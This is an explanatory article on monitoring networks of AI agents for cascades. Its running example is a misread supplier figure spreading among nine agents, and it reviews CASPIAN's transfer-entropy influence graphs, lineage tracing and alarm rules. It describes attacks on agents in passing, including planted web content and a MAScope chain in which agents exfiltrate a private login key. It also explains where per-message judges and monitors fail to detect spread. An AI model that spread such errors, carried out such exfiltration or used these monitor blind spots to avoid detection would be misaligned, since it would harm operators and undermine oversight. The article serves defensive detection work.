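# Detecting cascades in networks of AI agents and identifying the agents that start, relay and amplify them

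## What a cascade among AI agents is, and what the three roles mean

A cascade in a network of AI agents is the spread of a false claim or a harmful action from one agent to the next, with each agent that picks it up helping to spread it further. An agent here is a language model that acts in steps, with its own instructions, memory and tools. Companies and researchers combine agents into teams that divide up a task and build on each other's output, so many agents can end up basing their work on one agent's mistake. Research on cascades aims to detect them while the agents are still running and to identify which agents started the cascade, carried it across the network and increased its reach.

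### A wrong figure among nine agents

Suppose a manufacturer needs 12,000 castings within the year and leaves the planning to nine agents in two teams. In turn 1, a research agent looks up a supplier, misreads its annual capacity of 4,000 castings as 40,000, and stores the wrong figure in its team's shared memory. A turn is one round of interaction, and most monitors use it as their unit of time. In turn 2, a planner reads the entry and sends the figure to the purchasing team. In turn 3, that team's report writer puts it into a briefing for six colleagues. Four of the six act on the briefing in turn 4. One books freight, one drafts a contract, one cancels the backup supplier, and one writes the figure back to the research team's memory, marked as confirmed.

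A channel is a route by which one agent affects another. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026), the fullest published system for detecting cascades and naming the agents behind them, distinguishes four channels: messages, shared memory, the outputs of tools, and execution behaviour such as delays and errors. The castings figure passed through memory and messages. Under *CASPIAN*'s definition, influence that spreads is a cascade only if it also reinforces itself, which it does when agents reuse it, when it persists from turn to turn, and when the agents' reasoning converges. In the example, the feedback loop is complete at turn 4, when the research agent can find its own misreading in memory, where it looks like confirmation.

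The research agent is the origin, the agent through which the false claim entered the network. The planner is the bridge, an agent that carries a claim from one part of the network to another or from one channel to another. Here it did both. The report writer is the amplifier, the agent that increased the claim's reach most. These terms describe positions on a path and don't assign blame. If an attacker had planted the number 40,000 on the supplier's web page, the research agent would still be the origin, because the term covers only agents inside the network. An agent amplifies a claim only when other agents reuse what it sends. The report writer did so because four other agents built on its briefing, whereas a planner that sent a message to fifty agents, all of which ignored it, would have amplified nothing. One agent can hold several roles at once, as when a coordinator both reads the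 web and instructs every worker.

Of the two remaining recipients, one read the briefing and did nothing with it. The other checked the supplier's page and replied that 40,000 was wrong, so it does not carry the claim even though its reply contains the false figure. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as a carrier if its output entails the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without the claim. They exclude mentions that reject it. By this rule, the agent that cancelled the backup supplier is a carrier even if it never wrote the number down. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) similarly sorts agents into four observable states: the claim is absent, received, asserted or passed on, or rejected. Automatic scoring can mistake reporting an error for making it, as in an experiment re-scored by *A Contradiction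 Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026).

At turn 4, seven of the nine agents carry the claim, a coverage of 78%. Xie and colleagues call it false consensus when coverage exceeds a preset level and stays above it for a set number of rounds, so a spike that the team corrects in the next round does not count. Six of the seven carriers are "infected", the literature's term for agents that hold the error and pass it on although nobody attacked them or fed it to them directly.

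The castings cascade is gradual. It took four turns and depended on a memory entry that persisted after the turn in which the research agent wrote it. An abrupt cascade happens within one turn, for example when a coordinator broadcasts a corrupted instruction and all the workers follow it at once. A monitor has almost no time to stop an abrupt cascade, while in a gradual one each turn on its own provides only weak evidence.

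What was spreading also changed at turn 4, from a claim to an action, cancelling a contract. A colleague could check and retract the claim, but the supplier may not take the manufacturer back after the cancellation. Agents pass on some kinds of harmful content more readily than others. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) placed a single attacker in networks of different shapes. The attacker's misinformation spread through the whole network, and in a highly connected network it cut accuracy from 95.03% to 66.80%, but the agents jointly resisted biased and harmful content. The agents were 2024 models exchanging text, so the result is poor evidence that current agents would refuse to copy a harmful action.

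### When one agent is enough to start a cascade

The simplest formal picture is the threshold rule, which social scientists developed to explain riots, bank runs and the adoption of new technology. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, use a version with weighted influence to model people in institutions, and it carries over to agents directly. Agent i adopts the claim when

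Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ ≥ θᵢ

Here xⱼ is 1 if agent j has adopted the claim and 0 if not, wᵢⱼ is the strength of j's influence on i, and θᵢ is i's threshold. Adoption is permanent in this model.

If the report writer has a threshold of 0.5 and the planner's influence on it is 0.6, the planner alone is enough, and the briefing goes out. If the planner's influence is only 0.4, nothing happens at turn 3. Nothing happens at turn 4 either, because the carriers are the same and so the sum of their influences is unchanged. A second source with an influence of 0.1 would tip the writer.

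Harris and Topaz build an exact test on this observation. To check whether any single agent could start a cascade, they compare each agent's strongest incoming influence with that agent's threshold. If the influence is below the threshold for every agent, no single agent can start one. For two simultaneous starters, they add the two strongest influences on each agent, and so on for larger groups.

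Failing the test means only that the claim can start to spread. How far it spreads depends on how the thresholds are distributed. Harris and Topaz show this with two groups of ten agents that have the same average threshold, 4.5. In both groups, every agent watches all the others and each adopter counts as one. In the first group, the thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one agent at each value. The agent with threshold 0 adopts unprompted, which is enough for the agent with threshold 1 to adopt, and so on until all ten have adopted. In the second group, five agents have threshold 0 and five have threshold 9. The first five adopt at once, but the others each need nine adopters, so the cascade stops at half the group.

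Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents running on a small open model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether they would share it too. The probability of sharing usually rose gradually with the number of sharers, and it could differ even when the fraction of sharers was the same. It was at most 0.01 when 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. An influence estimate based only on the fraction of an agent's neighbours who carry a claim would treat these two cases as the same.

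A post's content mattered most when agents had few contacts. When 1 of 3 contacts had shared, agents passed on a post about gun rights with probability 0.82, and each of three other posts with probability 0.23 or less. This result resembles the sociologist Duncan Watts's condition for sparse networks, which says that a cascade can grow from a small start only if a single carrier can often convert a neighbour by itself. In networks of 1,000 agents with two contacts each on average, only the gun post jumped, from about 1.6% of agents at the start to 73% at the end. The spread of the other three posts increased smoothly with the number of initial sharers.

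The threshold also depends on how reliable the peers are and how credulous the agent is. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, gave small models a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and varied how many of ten peers endorsed it. An agent had a 50% chance of accepting a plausible forecast when 3 experts endorsed it, or when 9.4 unreliable peers did (an interpolated value). Agents told to be credulous accepted it after a single endorsement, and agents told to be sceptical never accepted it. Both experiments used models of 3 to 7 billion parameters that gave one-word answers, so the shape of the curves is a better guide to larger agents than the exact numbers are.

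In a rival model, any single exposure can be enough. Xie and colleagues give every carrier one independent chance per round to convert the next agent. If that chance is 0.4, two carriers convert the agent in a given round with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The model's curves closely match the observed spread in four network layouts. But a good fit to the overall curve is weak evidence about the rule individual agents follow, and the experiments that measured single agents found behavior closer to a threshold rule.

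If agents need reinforcement from several neighbours, a claim spreads better inside tight clusters than along isolated links. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations of 30 agents, it reached 67% of a clustered network on average and 43% of a random one with the same number of links. A single message across a bridge between teams will then often fail to spread the claim, unless the receiving agent trusts the sender strongly. In the same simulations, a consensus that needed strong outside pressure to form stayed at full strength after the pressure was gone, so removing the agent that started the cascade may change nothing if it happens late.

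### Busy cooperation and shared mistakes

Ordinary cooperation produces much of the same traffic. Before a deadline, the nine agents may exchange many times their usual number of messages, copy each other's text and converge on one plan, as their owner wants. Venkatesh and colleagues look for the difference in how long and how widely the agents' activity is coupled. In their harmless runs, activity fluctuated but did not stay coupled for long, while in successful attacks the coupling lasted for many turns. Failed attacks disturbed the pattern briefly before it recovered.

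A correct figure that everyone adopts can pass through the same three agents at the same speed as a false one, so no measure of the cascade's shape alone can distinguish them. A person or some other check has to examine the content.

Agents can also reach the same wrong answer without communicating. Suppose the purchasing team has its own research agent, which runs on the same model, opens the same supplier page and misreads it in the same way. Both agents now have the figure 40,000, though no message connects them. A monitor that infers transmission from the match will wrongly record that one agent passed the figure to the other, and isolating the first agent will leave the second still holding the wrong figure.

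Different AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports, for rough numerical estimates on one data set, a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two answers from the same model and 0.591 between those of different models. After the average error on each question was subtracted, the correlation between two teammates was close to zero (between −0.010 and +0.032), so the agreement came from the questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026)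 reports that mixing models helps only partly, because some problems are hard for all of them.

Messages add to this baseline. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agents that worked in a chain or debated were often more likely to succeed or fail together than agents that worked alone. A fair estimate of transmitted error therefore subtracts the matching errors that isolated agents make. In a hypothetical case where two agents give the same wrong answer in 20% of tasks when isolated and 30% when connected, communication can account for at most the extra 10 percentage points.

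For a single episode, the order of events is more useful. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses a design in which each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' reasoning and revises its answer. An agent that was wrong in the first round made its own mistake, while one that switched from right to wrong afterwards probably adopted another agent's mistake. Working systems rarely include such a first round, so they need lineage, a record of which earlier message, memory entry or tool output an agent used to produce a later one.

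Lineage also guards against the opposite confusion, mistaking repetition for independent agreement. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem. Four purchasing agents that cite the same briefing look like four independent sources but amount to one.

### Why checking each message can miss a cascade

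None of the messages in the castings example looks suspicious. "Annual capacity: 40,000" contains no instruction, insult or sign of an attack. The report writer's briefing passes a faithfulness test because it repeats exactly what the planner sent. Only the research agent's first entry differs from its source, and a checker can see that only by comparing it with the supplier's page. The later agents reason soundly from a false premise, and as they paraphrase one another, they soon lose the wording that a filter might search for.

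Venkatesh and colleagues measured how much it helps a judge to see more of a run. They had language models judge runs of AutoGen, a framework in which agents work through conversation, at a setting that raised false alarms on 5% of harmless runs. A judge that saw one turn at a time caught 41% of the attacks. The rate rose to 53% with the last five turns, 61% with the last ten, and 71% with the complete record. The complete record exists only after the run has ended, when the backup supplier has already received its cancellation. The researchers used these judges as baselines for their own proposed system, which is a reason for some caution about the absolute detection rates, but less about the steady rise as the judges saw more turns.

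### The measures

Those percentages are true-positive rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. Each is the share of attacks caught when the alarm is set to go off in 5 of 100 harmless runs, so catching 79 of 100 attacks gives 0.79. The share of alarms that are false can be much higher than 5% if attacks are rare.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless runs score 0.5 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Neither AUROC nor the true-positive rate necessarily measures how quickly an attack is detected. Venkatesh and colleagues compute both from the strongest evidence, whenever it appears in the run.

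The early detection rate measures how quickly a monitor flags attacks. If it flags 74 of 100 attacks within five turns, its rate is 0.74. Venkatesh and colleagues count from when the attack is injected in one passage and from when the cascade begins in another. These can be several turns apart if no agent reads a planted memory entry right away.

Top-1 accuracy for a role is the share of cascades in which the monitor ranks the correct agent first for that role. A monitor that ranks the true origin first in 86 of 100 cascades scores 0.86. In the nine-agent example, guessing the origin at random would score 0.11.

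## Recording the traffic and estimating who influences whom

Detecting a cascade and identifying the agents behind it both start from an influence graph, a map of the agents in which each arrow carries an estimate of how strongly one agent affects another. A monitor has to build this graph from logs, either by following references from each item back to its sources or by measuring how well one agent's activity predicts another's.

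### What to log

A record of messages alone would miss part of the castings cascade, because the planner took the wrong figure from shared memory. Venkatesh and colleagues collect data from all four channels and convert them into one format.

| Channel | What to log | Example from the castings case |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Text, sender, recipients, position in the turn | The planner's note to the purchasing team |
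| Shared memory | Reads and writes, content, a reference to the entry | The research agent's entry and the planner's reading of it |
| Tool outputs | Tool name, arguments, returned output, type of call or result | The supplier's page, the freight booking |
| Execution behaviour | Tokens used, delay, completion status, errors | A contract draft that takes far longer than usual |

The report writer's briefing might appear in a raw log as this line:

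`turn=3 agent=report_writer action=post to=purchasing_all id=m17 built_from=m12 text="Annual capacity: 40,000"`

CASPIAN turns such a line into an event with a source, a target, a channel, the content, and a short list of numbers describing the content. Here the source is the report writer and the channel is messages. The target is a group, but an arrow needs a single agent at each end, so CASPIAN splits a broadcast into one event for each agent that can see it. The briefing becomes six events with identical content, which record only that six colleagues had access to the figure. Four of them acted on it, one ignored it and one rejected it, and the influence estimate has to distinguish these cases.

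Influence through shared memory is harder to trace, because an agent may read an entry many turns after another agent wrote it. To draw an arrow from the research agent to the planner, the monitor has to look up who wrote the entry that the planner read, which it cannot do if the log doesn't identify the entry. CASPIAN also discards events between agents that have no possible connection in the system's design.

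A framework's own log usually records nothing after the tool call. If an agent runs a script that changes a file, and another agent later reads the file, the log may contain nothing that connects the two. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore distinguishes application-level logs, which cover prompts, messages and tool calls, from system-level logs, which cover processes, file access and network traffic. System-level logs can reveal a suspicious program, but not whether a user's request, a planted instruction or a model's mistake triggered it. Tools such as AgentSight try to connect the two levels by intercepting system calls and encrypted traffic in the operating system's kernel and matching them to the model responses that triggered them.

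Logs this detailed contain whatever the agents handle, including personal data and passwords. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues for end-to-end traceability but describes the trade-offs between security, scalability and privacy as unresolved.

### Lineage

The entry `built_from=m12` in the log line above records part of the briefing's lineage by linking it to the planner's note. Similar references link the note to the memory entry, and the memory entry to the supplier's page. Few systems keep such a record. Li and colleagues write that current multi-agent systems have no reliable audit trail linking a claim to its evidence and to whatever caused the agent to adopt it.

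*Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, by Wei, Shen and colleagues, describes MAScope, which reconstructs lineage from the agents' own logs and logs of kernel events. Each event has a subject, an operation, an object and a time. MAScope matches the two logs through synchronised timestamps and shared identifiers, such as process numbers, file paths and network addresses.

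In the MAScope example, a web agent downloads the file config.pdf, a code agent reads it and changes the script sqldump.sh, and an executor agent runs the script. The script reads a private login key and sends it to an unknown address. MAScope can link the download, reading, change and execution into one chain even if no agent mentions the key to another, because config.pdf appears in the first two steps and sqldump.sh in the last two.

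MAScope's graph contains files, processes and network addresses as well as agents. The supplier's page would be a node in it, and an investigator could see that the wrong figure came from a misreading of that page. CASPIAN's graph contains only agents, so an investigator could trace the figure no further back than the research agent.

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, developed the design further under the name AScope and measured how much the links contribute. They built ten attack scenarios of about 2,000 log entries each and had a language model search for the agents, files and processes involved in the attack. With the linked graph, the model reached an F1 score of 85.3%. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are malicious with the share of malicious items that the model finds.) With the same policies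 but only the raw logs, the same model scored 21.9%. AScope was worse at recovering whole attack paths. It found only 13 of 23, partly because it merged paths that shared nodes. The researchers designed the scenarios and labelled the paths themselves, and ten scenarios are a small sample, but a gap of more than 60 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence that kernel logs are necessary is weaker. Cai and colleagues also ran AScope on 645 recorded runs, without kernel logs, from AgentDojo, a public collection of attacks on agents. AScope caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks but also flagged 22.7% of the runs in which the attack had failed. They attribute these false alarms to the missing system-level evidence. However, the existing checker AlignmentCheck, using the same logs and underlying model, caught the same number of attacks and flagged only 9.8% of the failed ones, so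 the missing kernel logs can't be the only cause of AScope's false alarms.

Lineage can also carry warnings forward. *SafeFlow* (2026) links tasks, messages, tool events and agent states by their dependencies and gives each one a set of labels, called taint, that identify the risky inputs it depends on. If a monitor labelled the supplier's page as unverified, the label would pass to the memory entry, the planner's note and the briefing. The monitor could then step in before an agent relied on the labelled briefing to cancel a contract.

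Lineage shows what an agent had access to more reliably than what it used. The colleague that ignored the briefing and the one that cancelled the backup supplier have the same reference in their logs. If an agent has thirty messages in its context and the monitor counts all of them as parents of its next output, after a few turns almost every item descends from every earlier one. Counting only the sources that agents cite would give a cleaner graph, but agents may cite incorrectly or not at all.

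### Transfer entropy

Statistical methods give each arrow a strength. The simplest candidate is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It has no direction, and it can be high even when nothing passes between two agents. Suppose two agents alternate between drafting and checking every turn, each on its own schedule. Anyone who knows what one agent is doing also knows what the other is doing, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely states.

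The physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), proposed transfer entropy to solve this problem. It measures how much the source's past improves a prediction of the target's next state when the prediction already uses the target's own past. For a source J and a target I,

T(J→I) = Σ p(iₙ₊₁, iₙ, jₙ) log [ p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ, jₙ) / p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ) ]

Here iₙ and jₙ are the states of the target and the source at step n, and the sum runs over all combinations of states. This version uses one step of history; Schreiber's general formula allows longer histories. The denominator is the probability of the target's next state given its own past, and the numerator is the probability of that state given both the target's past and the source's state. If the source's state doesn't help predict the target's next state, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is zero.

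In the example of the two alternating agents, each agent's own past predicts its next step perfectly, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Schreiber found the same contrast in a simulated chain of coupled elements. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbours then had a mutual information of 1 bit but a transfer entropy of zero, and no information was flowing between them.

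Now suppose the planner is optimistic or cautious at random each turn, with equal probability, and the report writer copies the planner's last stance 90% of the time and takes the opposite one otherwise. The writer's own past doesn't help predict its next stance, so the denominator is 0.5. The numerator is 0.9 when the writer copies and 0.1 when it doesn't. The transfer entropy from planner to writer is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. The transfer entropy from writer to planner is zero, because the planner's stance is random each turn.

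*Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) writes the same quantity more compactly as I(iₙ₊₁ ; jₙ | iₙ), the mutual information between the target's next state and the source's current state, given the target's current state. Adding other variables after the bar gives conditional transfer entropy, which Schreiber suggests using when a known common cause drives both source and target. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) also describes a local version, which assigns a value to each time step instead of averaging over many. In the planner example, the local value is 0.85 bits for a turn in which the writer copies and −2.32 bits for one in which it doesn't.

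These probabilities are hard to estimate. Schreiber used 10,000 recorded steps in one simulation and ten runs of 100,000 steps in another. But a team of agents may finish in twenty turns, and its states are passages of text, which hardly ever repeat exactly. One solution is to estimate the probabilities with a language model. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) does this for online discussions by computing how probable a person's post is with and without another person's earlier posts in the model's context. In the castings case, this would measure how much likelier the writer's sentence about 40,000 castings becomes when the planner's note is in the context. The method requires a language model to evaluate the text for each pair of agents.

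*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) surveys another approach, training neural networks to estimate transfer entropy. It also notes that for series that follow a linear model with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, transfer entropy is equivalent to Granger causality, an older statistical test of whether one series improves the forecast of another. In that case, researchers can use correlations instead of estimating whole probability distributions.

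### CASPIAN's cheaper estimate

CASPIAN takes the Gaussian shortcut. For each arrow from agent i to agent j in channel c, it computes

a(t) = I( u(t) ; v(t) | h(t−1) )

where u(t) describes what the source did in turn t, v(t) describes what the target did, and h(t−1) summarises the target's earlier behaviour in that channel. The computation has four steps.

1. CASPIAN turns each event into compact vectors, which are short lists of numbers. For text it uses embeddings, which place passages with similar meanings close together, and for execution behaviour it uses the recorded delays, token counts and errors. If the planner sends the writer three messages in one turn, CASPIAN averages them.
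2. It keeps a running history of the target in which older turns count less and less. If the current turn had a weight of 0.3, for example, the previous turn would have 0.21 and the one before it 0.147. CASPIAN computes the score before it adds the current turn to the history. Otherwise the target's behaviour would help to predict itself.
3. It replaces each number with its rank among the values so far, fits the ranks to a bell curve, and updates a running estimate of the covariances, which measure how the numbers in the source, target and history vectors vary together. Recent turns again count more.
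4. It calculates the score from the covariances and sets any negative result to zero. It also pulls the covariances towards a simpler pattern, a standard correction called shrinkage that keeps the calculation stable when there is little data.

The source, target and history vectors stay separate until the last step, which keeps the computation small. Venkatesh and colleagues call this late interaction, a name taken from a technique used in search engines.

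The arithmetic is easiest to follow if each vector contains just one number. Without a history, the Gaussian formula for the score is

score = −½ ln(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between source and target. A correlation of 0.6 gives −½ ln(0.64), or 0.223 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.)

Now suppose that the target's history correlates 0.7 with the source and 0.8 with the target. Much of the agreement between the two may simply continue what the target was already doing. The partial correlation, which removes the part that the history explains, is

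(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.04 / 0.428 = 0.093

and the score falls to 0.004 nats. If the correlations with the history were only 0.1 and 0.2, the score would stay at 0.218. So the same correlation of 0.6 can produce a strong arrow or almost none.

A source can have influence even when its score is near zero. If the report writer has copied the planner for ten turns, the writer's history is already full of the planner's claims, so the planner's next message adds little to the prediction. The score then counts the planner's influence as the writer's own habit, which matters most for gradual cascades.

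CASPIAN also differs from Schreiber's formula in its timing. Schreiber uses the source's past to predict the target's next state, while CASPIAN compares source and target signals from the same turn. Swapping two variables doesn't change their mutual information, so the direction of an arrow depends on the sender and receiver in the log and on whose history goes into the formula. If the sender and receiver are swapped in the log, the arrow will point the wrong way.

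Short runs can also produce high scores by chance. Two unrelated series of ten turns typically have a correlation of about 0.33, which gives a score of 0.06 nats, more than ten times the 0.004 above. Shrinkage reduces these chance scores but can't eliminate them. Ranking the values also limits the method to relationships that mostly rise or mostly fall, so it can miss a target that reacts strongly to both very confident and very hesitant messages but not to anything in between.

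Finally, CASPIAN combines the four channels and rescales the result so that busy agents don't dominate the graph. It divides each arrow by the square root of the source's total outgoing influence times the target's total incoming influence. Suppose the report writer has arrows of 0.2 to six agents that have no other incoming arrows. Each arrow becomes 0.2 / √(1.2 × 0.2), or 0.41. Now suppose the planner's only outgoing arrow is 0.2 and is also the writer's only incoming arrow. It becomes 1. But an arrow of 0.004 in the same position would also become almost 1, so rescaling can make a very weak connection look strong.

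### What each part contributes

Venkatesh and colleagues replaced parts of CASPIAN one at a time and measured how well it still detected attacks.

| Version | AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | Attacks flagged within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity instead of transfer entropy | 0.748 | 0.534 | 0.575 |
| Plain mutual information | 0.797 | 0.603 | 0.630 |
| Full conditional transfer entropy | 0.908 | 0.752 | 0.696 |
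| Messages only | 0.806 | 0.612 | 0.606 |
| Messages, memory and tools | 0.883 | 0.753 | 0.712 |
| No rescaling for busy agents | 0.871 | 0.670 | 0.705 |
| Complete CASPIAN | 0.906 | 0.790 | 0.743 |

Cosine similarity, which measures only how alike two vectors are, performs worst. Mutual information does somewhat better, and the largest improvement comes from accounting for the target's history. The full transfer entropy and the low-compute version are practically tied on AUROC, but the low-compute version catches more attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and flags more of them early. The researchers attribute this to brief, accidental correlations that the full calculation picks up and the averaging in the low-compute version smooths out.

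CASPIAN catches 79% of attacks when it uses all four channels, but 61% when it uses only messages. Adding execution behaviour to the other three channels raises the share from 75% to 79%, even though delays and errors contain no claims.

The table shows how well CASPIAN detects attacks. It doesn't establish that individual arrows are correct, because a monitor could recognise an attack from a general rise in activity while getting many arrows wrong. A better test is whether the graph leads to the right agents. For that test, Venkatesh and colleagues took the correct answers from lineage, reconstructing each path from message references, memory reads and writes, and tool dependencies in the logs. They therefore tested a statistical method meant for systems that lack such records against those same kinds of records. Where a system already keeps good lineage, the statistics are most useful for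 weighting the recorded links, such as by separating the colleague who ignored the briefing from those who acted on it.

### When prediction is not influence

Venkatesh and colleagues call their arrows causal, but they mean only that one agent's activity helps to predict another agent's behaviour beyond what that second agent's own history predicts. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) warns against the usual causal reading of such results, because transfer entropy measures observed correlation and not direct effect, even though it has a direction and takes the past into account. Schreiber found that a sleeping patient's heart rate predicted breathing better than breathing predicted heart rate, but he noted that both could be responding to a common trigger.

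Researchers have long studied this problem in human social networks. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two ways people can appear to influence each other when they don't. One is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. In the paper's example, two students become friends because both have recently been injured. Their injuries also cause both to gain weight, so the weight gain seems to have spread from one to the other. The other is a shared environment, which affects connected people at the same time. Among agents, the equivalent of homophily is a team whose members run on the same model with similar instructions, and the equivalent of a shared environment is a web page or user request that they all read.

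Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that conditioning on the target's history does not solve the problem when hidden traits affect both who is connected and how people behave. Because friends have similar traits, a friend's past behaviour gives information about the target's traits, which affect what the target does next. The friend's past therefore predicts the target's future even if neither ever influences the other. The target's own past reflects its traits only imperfectly, so conditioning on it leaves part of this false signal in place.

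Asymmetry doesn't prove influence either. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which similar individuals formed ties but had no effect on each other. The past behaviour of an individual's contacts still predicted its behaviour, and where a tie ran in only one direction, the prediction was stronger one way than the other. Planners and writers have different jobs, so an arrow from planner to writer could likewise be stronger than its reverse even if neither agent influences the other.

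Venkatesh and colleagues claim that conditioning on history reduces false influence from shared prompts. This is plausible for a prompt that stays the same, since its effects are visible in the target's earlier behaviour, but it fails for inputs that change. Suppose a user sends both agents a new instruction every turn, and each agent's behaviour correlates 0.775 with it. Their behaviour then correlates 0.775 × 0.775 = 0.6 even if they ignore each other. The latest instruction is not in either agent's history, so conditioning on history leaves the score at 0.223 nats. If the monitor also conditions on the instruction, as Schreiber recommends for a known common cause, the partial correlation and the score are both exactly zero.

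CASPIAN avoids some of these errors because it scores only pairs of agents with an event between them. If two research agents misread the same supplier page and never communicate, it draws no arrow between them, but it can draw one if they exchange routine status reports.

The operator of an agent system is better placed than a sociologist to measure influence. According to Shalizi and Thomas, influence becomes measurable if the data capture the hidden traits that affect either behaviour or who is connected to whom. Operators usually choose the connections themselves and know every agent's model and instructions. They can also log which pages and files each agent reads and include them in the calculation. This advantage shrinks if agents choose their own partners while they work or read from sources that nobody logs.

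A comparison case can show how much false influence remains. Shalizi and Thomas describe a method by Elwert and Christakis that adds a third person who resembles the supposed influencer but can't have influenced the target. In an agent system, this could be an agent that has the same model and instructions as the planner but whose output the writer never reads. The comparison agent's score for influence on the writer estimates the false part of the planner's score, and only the rest counts as influence. Computing the comparison agent's score requires switching off CASPIAN's rule against pairs without events.

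*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses a related baseline, comparing how a model behaves with a given partner to how it behaves with a copy of itself. Its other measurements show why a baseline is needed. As conversations went on, the models used a narrower vocabulary and successive replies shared more wording, although their similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell. A monitor that compared wording would measure rising similarity every turn, whatever the agents were discussing.

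The most direct solution is to intervene. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) deletes a message that one agent sent to another and treats the resulting change in the recipient's decision as the message's full influence. It then blocks the recipient's attention to the message in different layers of the model to find where the influence takes effect. A monitor that only observes a live system can't intervene, but investigators can do so afterwards by replaying an episode with one agent's output changed.

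## Deciding from the influence graph that a cascade has begun

An influence graph changes every turn, in harmless runs as well as in cascades, so a monitor needs a rule for deciding which changes are serious. CASPIAN's rule uses only the strength and arrangement of the arrows, not whether any claim is true. Li and Zhang propose another early warning of this kind, based on the geometry of agents' interactions.

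### Two numbers for the whole graph

Each turn, CASPIAN puts the strengths of the arrows in a matrix with one row per sender and one column per receiver. It then calculates the matrix's two largest singular values. The largest, s₁, measures the strongest pattern of influence, meaning the combination of senders and receivers between which the most influence flows. The second largest, s₂, measures the strongest pattern in what remains after that pattern is removed.

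Suppose a coordinator influences eight workers with a strength of 0.5 each, and the workers influence nobody. All the arrows belong to one pattern, so s₁ is 0.5 × √8 = 1.41 and s₂ is 0. If the workers' replies then begin to influence the coordinator with a strength of 0.3 each, the new arrows form a second pattern, and s₂ rises to 0.3 × √8 = 0.85.

CASPIAN tracks the normalised gap between the two values:

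g = (s₁ − s₂) / s₁ = 1 − s₂/s₁

In the coordinator example, influence at first flows only outwards, from the coordinator's instructions to the other agents' replies. When the replies also begin to shape the next instructions, the gap falls from 1 to 0.40. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore treat a shrinking gap as a sign that agents are increasingly influencing one another.

The measurements fit this interpretation. The gap stayed high in harmless runs and fell after attacks. It fell gradually, by 59.2%, when the attack spread through messages; in steps, by 74.2%, when it spread through tools and memory; and almost at once, by 85.2%, when it involved several agents acting together.

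But the two values can't show whether the patterns are connected. If the planner influences the writer with a strength of 1.00 and the writer influences the planner with a strength of 0.40, they form a feedback loop, and s₁ is 1.00, s₂ is 0.40 and the gap is 0.60. All three numbers are the same if the writer has no influence on the planner but, in another team, an accountant influences a clerk with a strength of 0.40, even though there is then no feedback loop.

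### The alarm rule

Suppose s₁ and s₂ move from (1.00, 0.40) in one turn to (1.20, 0.66) in the next.

| Quantity | Turn before | Current turn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1.00 | 1.20 | Rises |
| s₂ | 0.40 | 0.66 | Rises |
| Energy, s₁ + s₂ | 1.40 | 1.86 | Grows by a factor of 1.33 |
| Ratio, s₂/s₁ | 0.40 | 0.55 | Phase shift of 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 |
| Normalised gap | 0.60 | 0.45 | Narrows by 0.15 |

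CASPIAN's watch condition holds if the energy grows, s₁ grows and the gap narrows. All three happen here, so CASPIAN records this turn as the onset, the first turn with signs of a cascade. It then applies three further tests.

The phase-shift test is meant to detect an abrupt change in structure. The phase shift is the proportional change in the ratio s₂/s₁, and the test passes if the phase shift is larger than the amount the gap has narrowed. Here the phase shift is 0.375 and the gap has narrowed by 0.15, so the test passes.

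The cross-channel test measures how evenly influence spreads over the four channels. It uses the normalised entropy

H = −Σ p log p / log 4

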